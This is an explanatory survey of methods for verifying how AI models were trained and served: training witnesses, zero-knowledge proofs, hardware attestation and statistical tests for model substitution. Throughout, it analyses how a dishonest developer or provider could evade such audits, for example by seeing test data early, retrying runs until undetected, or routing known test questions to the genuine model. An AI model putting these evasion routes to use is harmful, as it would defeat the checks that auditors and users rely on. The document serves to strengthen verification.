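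*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the storage. After each pass through the data, the trainer registers a Merkle root of the latest checkpoints on a ledger. The verifier chooses segments only after this, using a random value that did not exist earlier, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the paper's tests. Registering the checkpoints before the sample is chosen matters for any random check, because a trainer who knew the sample in advance could make sure to carry out those segments honestly.

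They also tried to detect false runs from statistics, without re-running anything. This caught some kinds of tampering, but invented runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only re-running exposed them. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, and the complete check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trained a model for comparison. For large models, the finding about statistics is probably more useful than the complete system.

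### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the checking to the developer's own machines and run it during training. A separate program runs beside the training software, records every weight update and repeats a random sample of them. The developer then publishes the signed record, which a verifier can check without repeating the training and, in some cases, without seeing the data.

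For each update, the program goes through these steps:

1. It records a compact sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state (the running averages that the training software carries from one step to the next) and a hash of the batch of data.
2. The training software performs the update, and the program records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The program calculates a random number from the record so far. With the setting used in the main tests, this selects 1% of updates for replay.
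4. For a selected update, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The developer cannot tell which updates the program will replay until their results have been recorded. Changing an old record would break the chain of hashes. Each key signs only one record, so someone who steals the current key cannot use it to re-sign earlier records. The program also records a hash of the training code and measures its size, because a developer could otherwise hide data inside the code.

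The sketch avoids having to save or hash all the weights at every step. The program multiplies each group of weights by a set of fixed random numbers and adds up the results. Take the three weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the multipliers ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. The sketch is

⅔ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.9

If someone changes the first weight to 0.6, the sketch becomes 1.1. To keep it at 0.9, they would have to change at least one other weight. With 20 sets of multipliers instead of one, a hidden change would have to involve at least 21 weights in the group. This makes small edits hard to hide, and larger ones are easier to notice in a replay.

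Replaying single updates is much more likely to catch a long false stretch than re-running whole segments. If k updates are false and the program replays 1% of all updates, the chance of selecting at least one false update is 1 − 0.99^k. The next table applies this formula to the fictional run, again assuming that a replay exposes any false update it covers.

| False updates | 20 of 100 segments re-run | 1% of updates replayed |
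|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 in one segment | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 in one segment | 20% | Over 99.99% |
| 5,000 in five segments | 68% | Almost 100% |

The replays also repeat 1% of the training instead of 20%. Neither method is much use against a single false update, and a developer might need only a few updates to teach a model something harmful.

### Asking whether a document was used

People can also check the record for particular texts. For every batch, the program hashes each run of consecutive tokens of a set length. If the length were three words, "the cat sat on the mat" would produce separate hashes for "the cat sat", "cat sat on" and so on. The novelist's lawyers could hash passages from her books in the same way and search the record for matching hashes.

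A match would show that the developer had trained on the passage. If there is no match, the passage does not appear in that form in any recorded batch, and the replays make it unlikely that the developer used many unrecorded batches. Liu and Sharma stress that the search can show that a text was absent, which earlier statistical tests could not do. The search finds only exact wording, so it would miss a translation or a paraphrase. Outsiders can also use it to test guesses about data the developer would rather keep private.

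### How well it worked

Liu and Sharma tested the program by replacing, adding and removing training text while it replayed 1% of updates. It caught almost every change that was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. It also caught added text that the memorisation test missed. The comparison is a little unfair to Choi and colleagues, who had already reported that weakness and relied on re-running to make up for it.

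In another test, Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch. Comparing sketches detected every attempt. Their mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. A replay compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and just one randomly chosen weight, so the guarantee provides little protection against a false update that leaves the sketch and optimizer state unchanged. Comparing more weights in each replay would strengthen the guarantee.

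The models tested ranged from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With the system, the largest took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a 100-day run would take up to 119 days. The model was split across two processors, a setup that suits the system especially well because it can do much of its work while the processors exchange data. The fictional developer's model is more than six times larger, and models at the leading companies are larger still and train on thousands of processors. The overhead might stay low at that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

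### Who controls the signing program

These checks all depend on the program that replays the updates and signs the records. It runs on the developer's machines and holds a secret key. A developer that could make it sign false records would not need to defeat any other check. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy its code for use elsewhere, or modify it without invalidating the record.

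Liu and Sharma's mathematical argument allows for a version in which cryptography proves that the program ran correctly. That would be slow, so the version they built relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the program to make its key and workings hard to extract. Parts of the program run in the same environment as the developer's own code, and Liu and Sharma call the protection there "best-effort".

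The assumption is reasonable for the purpose Liu and Sharma emphasise, helping researchers trust one another's published results, because a student who wants to exaggerate a result is unlikely to spend months taking apart a security program. The assumption is much less safe for a company with a lot of money at stake. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest trainer has the powers of an ordinary user on the machine, but an AI company also controls the operating system and the hardware.

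No one has done a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma instead asked an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 to produce a false record that would pass the check, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This rules out some easy mistakes, but it is weak evidence about what a team of specialists could do in several months.

A developer might also abandon any run in which a replay exposes its cheating and try again until a run escapes detection. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma have the signing program generate a fresh random number for each run, while the verifier registers only one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. They say a cheat would need about 100 full training runs to succeed by luck, but that figure depends on how many updates are false. With 300 false updates the average would be about 20 runs, and with one false update the first run would succeed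 99% of the time. The protection therefore comes from the rule about abandoned runs, which someone independent has to enforce.

The starting weights could also contain hidden training. Liu and Sharma give the verifier a copy of these weights and assume that inspection would reveal any substantial hidden training. If the model starts from random numbers, the verifier can confirm this with the seed method of Choi and colleagues. If it starts from existing weights, inspection is not enough, and the verifier should ask for a record of the earlier training, as Jia and colleagues do.

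Auditors are not allowed to use an electronic confirmation service that the audited company could override, and a signing program on the developer's own machines raises the same concern. The developer could run the program in secure hardware, but the auditor would then have to trust the hardware's maker. The auditor could instead repeat some of the replays on a separate machine, which would require access to the data and weights for those updates.

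## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

To repeat a replay on a separate machine, an auditor needs some of the developer's data and weights, which the developer may not want anyone to see. Companies have a similar concern about their books, so financial auditors keep what they see confidential, and outsiders rely on their report. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead proves a statement about its model or data, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the data.

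### Proving a total without showing the invoices

Suppose the furniture maker wants to prove that three secret invoices add up to $9,000. It can use a kind of commitment that allows addition. To commit to an amount of x thousand dollars, it picks a secret random number r, calculates

2^x × 3^r

and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| | Amount x | Random number r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
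| Invoice 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Invoice 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Invoice 3 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The company publishes the commitments 6, 3 and 18, the total amount and the total of the random numbers. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the three commitments should be a commitment to the total. The verifier calculates 6 × 3 × 18 = 324, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 2^9 × 3^10, which also leaves 2, so they accept the total.

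The verifier learns nothing else about the invoices. Amounts of 1, 1 and 7 with random numbers 1, 5 and 4 would have produced the same three commitments and the same totals. With numbers this small, the company could find a false total that passes. Real systems choose from about 2^255 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to cheat.

### From a total to a neural network

A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose the hidden inputs are 3 and 5, the hidden weights are 2 and 4, and the developer claims that the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Multiplying commitments only adds the hidden numbers, so the verifier needs another method, called sumcheck:

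1. The developer commits to the four hidden numbers.
2. It finds the straight line that equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, which is 3 + 2x. The line for the weights is 2 + 2x.
3. It multiplies the two lines and sends the verifier the result, 6 + 10x + 4x².
4. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 6 and 20, and checks that they add up to 26.
5. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The developer proves from its commitments that the lines reach 17 and 16 there.
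6. The verifier checks that 17 × 16 = 272 and that the formula from step 3 also gives 272.

In step 5, the first line's value at 7 is −6 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 17. This is a weighted sum of the hidden inputs, so the developer can prove it with the commitments from the invoice example. A developer who claimed an output of 27 would have to send a false formula in step 3. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x, so the verifier's random choice of x would almost certainly expose the false one. This example reveals 17 and 16, but a full zero-knowledge system hides such values too.

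*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how sumcheck handles longer sums. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2^30 terms takes 30 rounds. For functions that are hard to express as sums and products, such as exponentials, the system uses a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair used is in the table.

These methods work with whole numbers, so the developer usually proves statements about a copy of the model with rounded weights. Someone still has to show that the model in use is that copy.

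### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof:

- Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement if both sides follow the procedure. It has nothing to do with the auditor's completeness assertion, that nothing is missing from the record.
- Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false statement.
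- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether someone who does not know the hidden data could have produced messages that look the same. In the invoice example, anyone told the total could invent three amounts that add up to 9 and publish commitments just as convincing.

The developer can produce the proof without the verifier present by calculating each "random" choice as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The resulting file can be checked later by anyone.

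Soundness can be far stronger than the confidence an auditor gets from a sample. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a cheating developer's chance of success at about 1 in 2^127, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The auditor of the furniture maker's invoices accepted a risk of nearly 1 in 20. But the proof gives this confidence only for the exact statement proved.

Two statements are easy to confuse:

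- The training claim: "This model came from training on this data."
- The score claim: "This model scores this value on this test."

The zkLLMPoT system proves a model's score, but a model trained on pirated novels could get the same score as one trained on licensed novels. The name is confusing because "PoT" stands for "proof of training."

### Proving every step of training

To prove the training claim, the developer has to prove that it ran every training step correctly on the committed data, starting each step from the weights the previous one produced.

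Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of this kind in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks with a system called Kaizen.

Allen and colleagues describe another system from 2024, ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The developer then runs a check chosen by an auditor on the hidden data or model and proves the result. For instance, the novelist's lawyers could ask whether the committed data contains certain passages from her books.

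The table gives the costs that Liang and colleagues list. VGG-11 and MobileNet v2 are networks for recognizing images.

| System | Model | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | The whole training | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One training step | About 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
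| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step | About 5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |

The proofs are quick to check but slow to generate. At Kaizen's rate, proving the fictional developer's 100,000 training steps would take about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. The developer's model is also about 1,300 times larger than VGG-11, and each training step uses about 10,700 documents. The developer could spread the work over many machines, but it would still have to pay for all the computing.

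Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so many computing resources. The developer has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, commit to these values, and move them in and out of memory. The values take up far more space than the weights. Many proof systems also use numbers about 256 bits long, whereas AI chips work best with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Researchers have since applied proofs of training to other kinds of models. *ZKBoost* (2026), for example, covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. For large language models, most work has focused on fine-tuning, which takes fewer steps than training from scratch and can leave most of the model unchanged.

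### Proofs of fine-tuning

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that proves each LoRA step was computed correctly, including the predictions, the error calculation and the update. They tested it on open LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The system is now called VeriLoRA. According to Xia and colleagues, a proof takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Wang co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

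Even so, the proofs are practical for a small job. If the hospital fine-tuned the fictional developer's model for 1,000 steps, each as large as those in the tests, the proofs would take up to 69 hours. They could show that the hospital started from the developer's release, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. They would not show how the developer trained that release.

The hospital would also have to prove that the documents used in each training step came from the dataset it had declared. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a proof of each step with a Merkle commitment to the data, its sources and its licences. The system also proves that the developer followed a declared rule for choosing documents, and it can enforce a limit on how many come from each source. It then merges the proofs of all the steps into one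 file of 4 to 6 megabytes.

Akgül and colleagues claim that a proof takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. But Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so these times do not show that Akgül's system is faster than VeriLoRA. A smaller model could explain the difference.

### Binding an answer to a dataset

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to avoid the computation needed to prove each training step. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, including a root hash. A company fine-tunes a model on the data and commits to the change in the weights. With each answer the model gives, the company proves that it holds a validly signed description, that the committed change is the difference between the original and new weights, and that it has correctly combined this change with numbers derived from the description.

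The researchers tested the system on a model with 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. The paper reports that making a proof took between under a second and 122 seconds, but does not clearly explain the difference.

The procedure does not support Namazi and colleagues' claim that their proofs give statistical assurance that only a model trained on the claimed data could have ended up with these weights. A company could obtain a signed description of the claimed data, train on different data and commit to the resulting change in the weights. All the equations would still hold, because none of them depends on how the company arrived at the new weights. The formal soundness result covers forged signatures on the description of the data, but not a company that holds the authorized dataset and never uses it.

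ZKPROV offers good evidence that a company has a signed description of an approved dataset, but not that the company trained the model on that dataset. Using it as evidence of training is a little like showing an auditor a genuine supply contract as evidence that the goods arrived.

### Proving a score with zkLLMPoT

The score claim is much cheaper to prove because the developer only has to run the finished model, however many steps the training took. In zkLLMPoT, the process goes as follows:

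1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average error in predicting the next word, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer fixes the model's design and commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the result and the values inside the model.
5. Starting from the output, the developer uses sumcheck and lookup tables to prove that each layer's output follows from its weights and the output of the layer before.
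6. The auditor checks that the layers fit together and that the result is within the range.

The auditor can choose other measures, such as the difference in error between two groups of people, or the error on a passage from one of the novelist's books. An unusually low error on the passage would suggest that the model had memorized it, but a normal error would not show that the developer left the book out of the training data, since a model can learn from a book without memorizing it.

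Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These times cover selected operations for a single text of 512 tokens. They measured each operation separately, using synthetic numbers in arrays the size of those in real models, and added up the times. Some figures are estimates based on measurements at other sizes. A complete proof for a real model could take longer.

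The times also leave out committing to the weights, which would take about half an hour for the fictional developer's model at the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. The developer could reuse the commitment in later audits.

Liang and colleagues call their system, zkLLMPoT, more efficient than earlier ones because it handles a far larger model in less time than Kaizen needs for one training step. The comparison is misleading because Kaizen proves that a training step took place and zkLLMPoT does not. A zkLLMPoT proof does not show which data the developer used. Liang and colleagues warn against reading its certificates as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

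### Commit first, test afterwards

Step 2 must come before step 3, because a developer who sees the test before committing to a model can prepare one that does well on those questions and badly on others. The proof of its score would be valid, but the score would be a poor guide to how the model performs in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to a developer who knows the test data.

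One proposal is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample of test questions. Because the developer can no longer change the model, the sample is independent of it, and the auditor can use ordinary statistics to estimate how the model would perform on similar questions.

Suppose an insurance company uses a hidden model to approve or deny claims, and the auditor wants it to be wrong in at most 5% of cases. A sample may make a model look slightly better or worse than it is, so the auditor allows a margin of 2 percentage points and passes any model that is wrong on up to 7% of the sample. For n questions and a margin of δ,

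chance of a wrong decision ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and a margin of 0.02, this is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one with a rate above 9% will almost certainly fail. A model with a rate between 5% and 9% could pass or fail. The auditor can therefore promise only that the model is wrong in at most 9% of cases, which is weaker than the original requirement.

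Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because δ is squared in the formula. With 40,000 questions, the auditor could promise an error rate of at most 7% with the same confidence. If the questions were 512-token texts for a large language model, 10,000 separate proofs at 131 seconds each would take one graphics processor about 15 days, not counting the operations that the zkLLMPoT timings exclude.

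The auditor also needs new questions for each audit, because a developer that has seen much of an old test can prepare its next model for that test. Public benchmarks are unsuitable for the same reason. Collecting thousands of fresh insurance claims with known correct decisions could be expensive. The results also apply only to claims of the same kind, so if the insurer starts selling policies in another country, the old audit may no longer be a good guide to the model's accuracy.

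The developer can show outsiders that it committed to its model before the auditor drew the sample by registering the commitment in a transparency log before the draw. The log should also record how many models the developer has submitted. A bad model has at most a 0.07% chance of passing once, but a developer that submitted 1,000 bad models could have a nearly 50% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor must keep the questions secret until the developer has committed, because a leak would defeat the procedure.

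Drawing fresh questions does not solve the equivalent problem for proofs of training, because the developer has to choose the training data. For data about individuals, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would let the developer prove that the records came from different people. They leave it to future research to make this efficient and prove it secure. Signatures would not help much with text collected from the web, because few authors sign what they publish there.

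### Proving each answer

After the audit, the insurer could quietly switch to another model. It can rule this out by attaching to every decision a proof that the committed model produced that decision from the customer's claim. The customer then checks that the commitment is the one the auditor approved.

This might be practical for a small model that makes one decision per claim, but a chatbot produces hundreds of tokens per answer. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a 2,048-token prompt. Another can prove up to 174 tokens per minute, but only for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

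In a blog post that was not peer reviewed, a vendor claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That would be about 18 times as fast as the GPT-2 result, on a model 250 times larger. If the figure is right, proofs could become practical for some chatbots, but other researchers should reproduce it before anyone relies on it. For now, trusted execution environments are the faster option for most large models, though users have to trust the chip maker.

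## Hardware attestation in training and in service

A trusted execution environment lets a developer run ordinary training or chatbot software at close to full speed and give outsiders evidence of what ran. The processor isolates the program from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, and signs a report of what it loaded. This would protect Liu and Sharma's signing program better than scrambled code does, but the isolation has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner.

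### Measuring and signing

Suppose an auditor wants evidence that the fictional developer trained its model with an agreed program. Hardware attestation works roughly like this:

1. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the developer cannot reply with an old report.
2. As the processor loads the program, it hashes the software. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The program runs, and hashes its inputs and results.
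4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the other hashes and the random number. The signing key traces back to a secret in the chip that the machine's owner cannot read.
5. The auditor checks the signature using the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.

The auditor needs to obtain the expected measurement independently, for example by building the program from its published source code and hashing the result. If the developer had added a line that slips extra documents into the training, the measurement would differ from the expected one. If that line was already in the version the auditor approved, the report would pass, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does.

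### Laminator

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used hardware attestation to support the claims in model cards. Separate isolated programs described a dataset, trained a model, tested it and ran it, and each produced a signed report that a reader of the card could check. The researchers used SGX, an Intel technology that isolates a single program.

The attestation reports added at most 0.32% to the training time. The smallest model took less than a millisecond to produce a single answer, but the report added about 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues cut the added time to under a millisecond by having the processor attest a signing key once. The isolated program then signed each answer with that key.

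Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and all of their models sorted records into categories rather than generating text. The system ran without a graphics processor. Training a network with 2 million parameters on film reviews took 59 hours, so the system is too slow to train a modern language model.

### PAL\*M step by step

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. Three of the researchers had also worked on Laminator. The system uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode.

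Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the fictional developer's model on such a machine and a regulator wants evidence of how it did so.

1. The Intel processor measures a virtual machine containing the PAL\*M software and starts it in isolation.
2. The regulator names the operation, the model, the data and the settings, and sends a value that will tie the report to this request. The hospital's machine saves the files on its ordinary disk.
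3. PAL\*M reads the files into protected memory and hashes what it reads. If someone has altered a file on the disk, the report will contain the hash of the altered version.
4. The fine-tuning runs on both processors, which exchange data over a protected channel. The H100 supplies a signed report of its own firmware and settings. If the hospital had substituted an unprotected graphics processor, this report would be missing.
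5. PAL\*M hashes the finished model and puts all the hashes into a report, along with the regulator's value.
6. The processor adds the measurement of the virtual machine. A separate Intel component then checks the report and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote.
7. The regulator checks the quote, comparing the measurements with reference values from Intel, NVIDIA and whoever vouches for the model and data.

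Unlike the hospital's signature, the quote is evidence that the hospital started from the developer's release and used the data it named. The hospital can also link several quotes, because the hash of the prepared data in one should match the hash of the training data in the next.

Other people can check the quote later without contacting the hospital. Because they could not send a random number when the quote was made, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest basing the regulator's value on a timestamp. For single answers, they prefer published random numbers that expire, which make it harder for a company to run the model many times and show only a favourable result.

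### Hashing data in random order

Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the training program reads documents from disk, usually in random order. If the program hashed the whole dataset beforehand, the owner could then replace a document before the program used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each document as the program reads it. With an ordinary running hash, every shuffle would give a different result, and there would be no expected value to compare it with.

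PAL\*M solves this with an incremental multiset hash, which does not depend on the order. It turns each document and its position in the dataset into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime q:

MSH = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

For example, take q = 23 and three documents whose numbers are 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23, regardless of the order in which the program reads the documents. If someone replaces the third document with one whose number is 13, the product becomes 455 and the remainder becomes 18. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime so that nobody can feasibly find a replacement that gives the same remainder.

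Each hash includes the document's position because the owner controls the disk. If the program requests document 2 and the disk returns document 5, the product will contain h(d₅, 2) instead of h(d₂, 2), and the result will not match.

The fictional developer has published a Merkle root, not a multiset hash. It can link the two with one extra run in which PAL\*M reads the collection, calculates both values and reports them together. Chantasantitam and colleagues timed a similar run, which linked a multiset hash to an ordinary hash, at 3.65 milliseconds per record. At that speed, the developer's 2^30 documents would take one processor core about 45 days, or 100 cores about half a day. The developer would need to do this only once for each version of the data.

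### What PAL\*M costs

The largest model in the tests was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested two models with about 4 billion, but the only model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million. The table compares running times with and without PAL\*M's measurements. "On disk" means the program read the data during the run.

| Operation | Model | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
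|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, data on disk | GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | Llama 3.1 | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Compressing the weights | Llama 3.1 | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| A multiple-choice test, data on disk | Llama 3.1 | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts | Llama 3.1 | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
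| Single-prompt test | Llama 3.1 | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Preparing data on disk | None | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives the overhead as under 11% for common operations, which is slightly too low. Two of these operations come to 11.2% and 11.4%, even though Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total including the extra time, which makes the percentages smaller. The overhead is still modest for anything that involves a lot of computing. Training GPT-2 took only about 0.01% longer when the data fitted in protected memory.

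Single prompts are slow mostly because PAL\*M first hashes the 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds. A chat session spreads that time over many answers.

These figures also leave out any slowdown from the protected environment itself, because both versions ran inside it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured that slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. The protected environment reduced tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs.

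None of this shows that PAL\*M would work for training at a leading AI company, which uses thousands of processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could report on its own share of the data, but leave combining and checking those reports to future work.

### Who has to be trusted

An attestation quote is a little like a bank's reply to an auditor, because an outside company with no obvious interest in the result signs it. But the processor that produces the quote may be in the developer's building, whereas a bank keeps its records on its own premises.

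Anyone relying on the quote has to trust several things:

- Intel and NVIDIA designed and built the protections correctly.
- Nobody has obtained the secret keys, since a thief could sign false reports.
- The measured software does what its authors say it does.
- Nobody with physical access has interfered with the machine.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program to search for attacks on a simplified model of their protocol. It found none, but they assume that the processors and the PAL\*M software are trustworthy. They also leave out side channels, such as timing or power use, which can reveal a secret key.

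The software can contain errors even if nobody has tampered with it. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a training method designed to protect privacy. Attestation can confirm that the developer used the method, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

PAL\*M also does not cover physical attacks. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated protections of this kind, and chip makers usually respond that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. This limitation matters more to an auditor worried about the developer than to a customer worried about hackers, because the developer can open the machine at any time. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a quote from a data centre that the developer does not control.

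### How the served model can differ

Suppose the auditor approves the fictional developer's model in March. By June, without changing the name users see, the developer might have fine-tuned the model again, compressed its weights to save memory, started sending some questions to a smaller model, or rewritten the instructions that accompany every question.

Providers have ordinary reasons to make such changes. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may move requests to another version when the requested one is busy. *API-TAIL* lists settings that honest providers choose but don't document, such as the amount of randomness and whether to penalize repeated words. So a difference does not prove deception, and the auditor has to decide in advance which differences are material.

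Some differences between the audited model and the service are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so English questions sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters. The weights could have matched the audited ones exactly, and a measurement of the software would also have matched if the auditor had approved the faulty version.

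Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Someone therefore has to detect the change, and the evidence can come from hardware attestation of the serving machine, a statistical comparison of its answers, or recomputation of a sample of them.

### Attesting the serving machine

*Attestable Audits* proposes using hardware attestation so that the serving machine reports hashes of its software and model, which the user compares with those in the audit report. This detects even a single changed weight, but it detects new instructions only if the hashes cover them.

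The provider has to cooperate and needs suitable processors. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders need open-source serving software and a way to verify the model's hash. The provider could also attest one machine but send most questions to others. To prevent this, the user's software should refuse to send a question to any machine without a valid report, and the protected program should hold the key needed to decrypt the question.

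### Comparing answers through the public interface

Statistical tests can be run without the provider's help, but many work poorly. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of full models from those of compressed versions. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had reached about 98% when the models came from different families. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on one well-known test and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

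A dishonest provider can also hide a substitution by mixing the substitute's answers with the real model's. Cai and colleagues tried a test that compares two collections of answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. A provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Financial auditors vary their tests for much the same reason.

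*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for a few odd answers among many normal ones. The auditor runs the claimed model privately and calculates how surprising each answer is according to that model:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If the expected surprise is 60 and the standard deviation is 5, an answer with a surprise of 62 has a z of 0.4, and one with a surprise of 80 has a z of 4. The auditor first adjusts for the provider's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, and then counts the answers with a z above 3. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider fees.

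The researchers tested the method on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the highest false-alarm rate for any of them was 6.9%. That is tolerable for one audit, but at that rate a service audited separately every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Detection depended heavily on the substitute. The researchers simulated providers that replaced 10% of the answers and found a median detection rate of 99% across 16 combinations of substitute and setting. An auditor would especially want to detect an unannounced return to an older version, but when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the rate ranged from zero to 69%. In the worst case, doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help.

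Under the same conditions, a test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the main substitutes. The API-TAIL researchers adapted and calibrated that test themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and check whether the average log probabilities shift. They report that this can detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The method can detect a change since the first measurement but cannot show that the first model was the right one, so the auditor should take that measurement at the time of the audit. A provider can defeat the method by withholding log probabilities. Cai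 and colleagues report that Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not offer them in March 2025.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor with a copy of the model can run the same questions through it and compare the answers. Hardware noise, which also affects training, makes exact comparison unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, set to always pick the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 attempts.

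Token-DiFR allows for a little noise. To choose each token, the serving software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the auditor start from the same random seed, they get the same random numbers.

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The provider and the auditor should both choose "dog", even if hardware noise shifts a score by 0.01. If the provider returned "cat", the auditor would record a gap of 0.3 between the two words' scores. One gap is weak evidence, but a compressed model produces more and larger gaps than an uncompressed one. The auditor can also process a finished answer all at once, often handling three to five times as many tokens per second as when generating it.

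In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. With false alarms held to 1%, the method almost perfectly separated honest services from ones using weights compressed to 4 bits after 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method did much better when both sides used the same equipment than when the auditor had to allow for several kinds of hardware. In that second case, for the largest model, its standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens.

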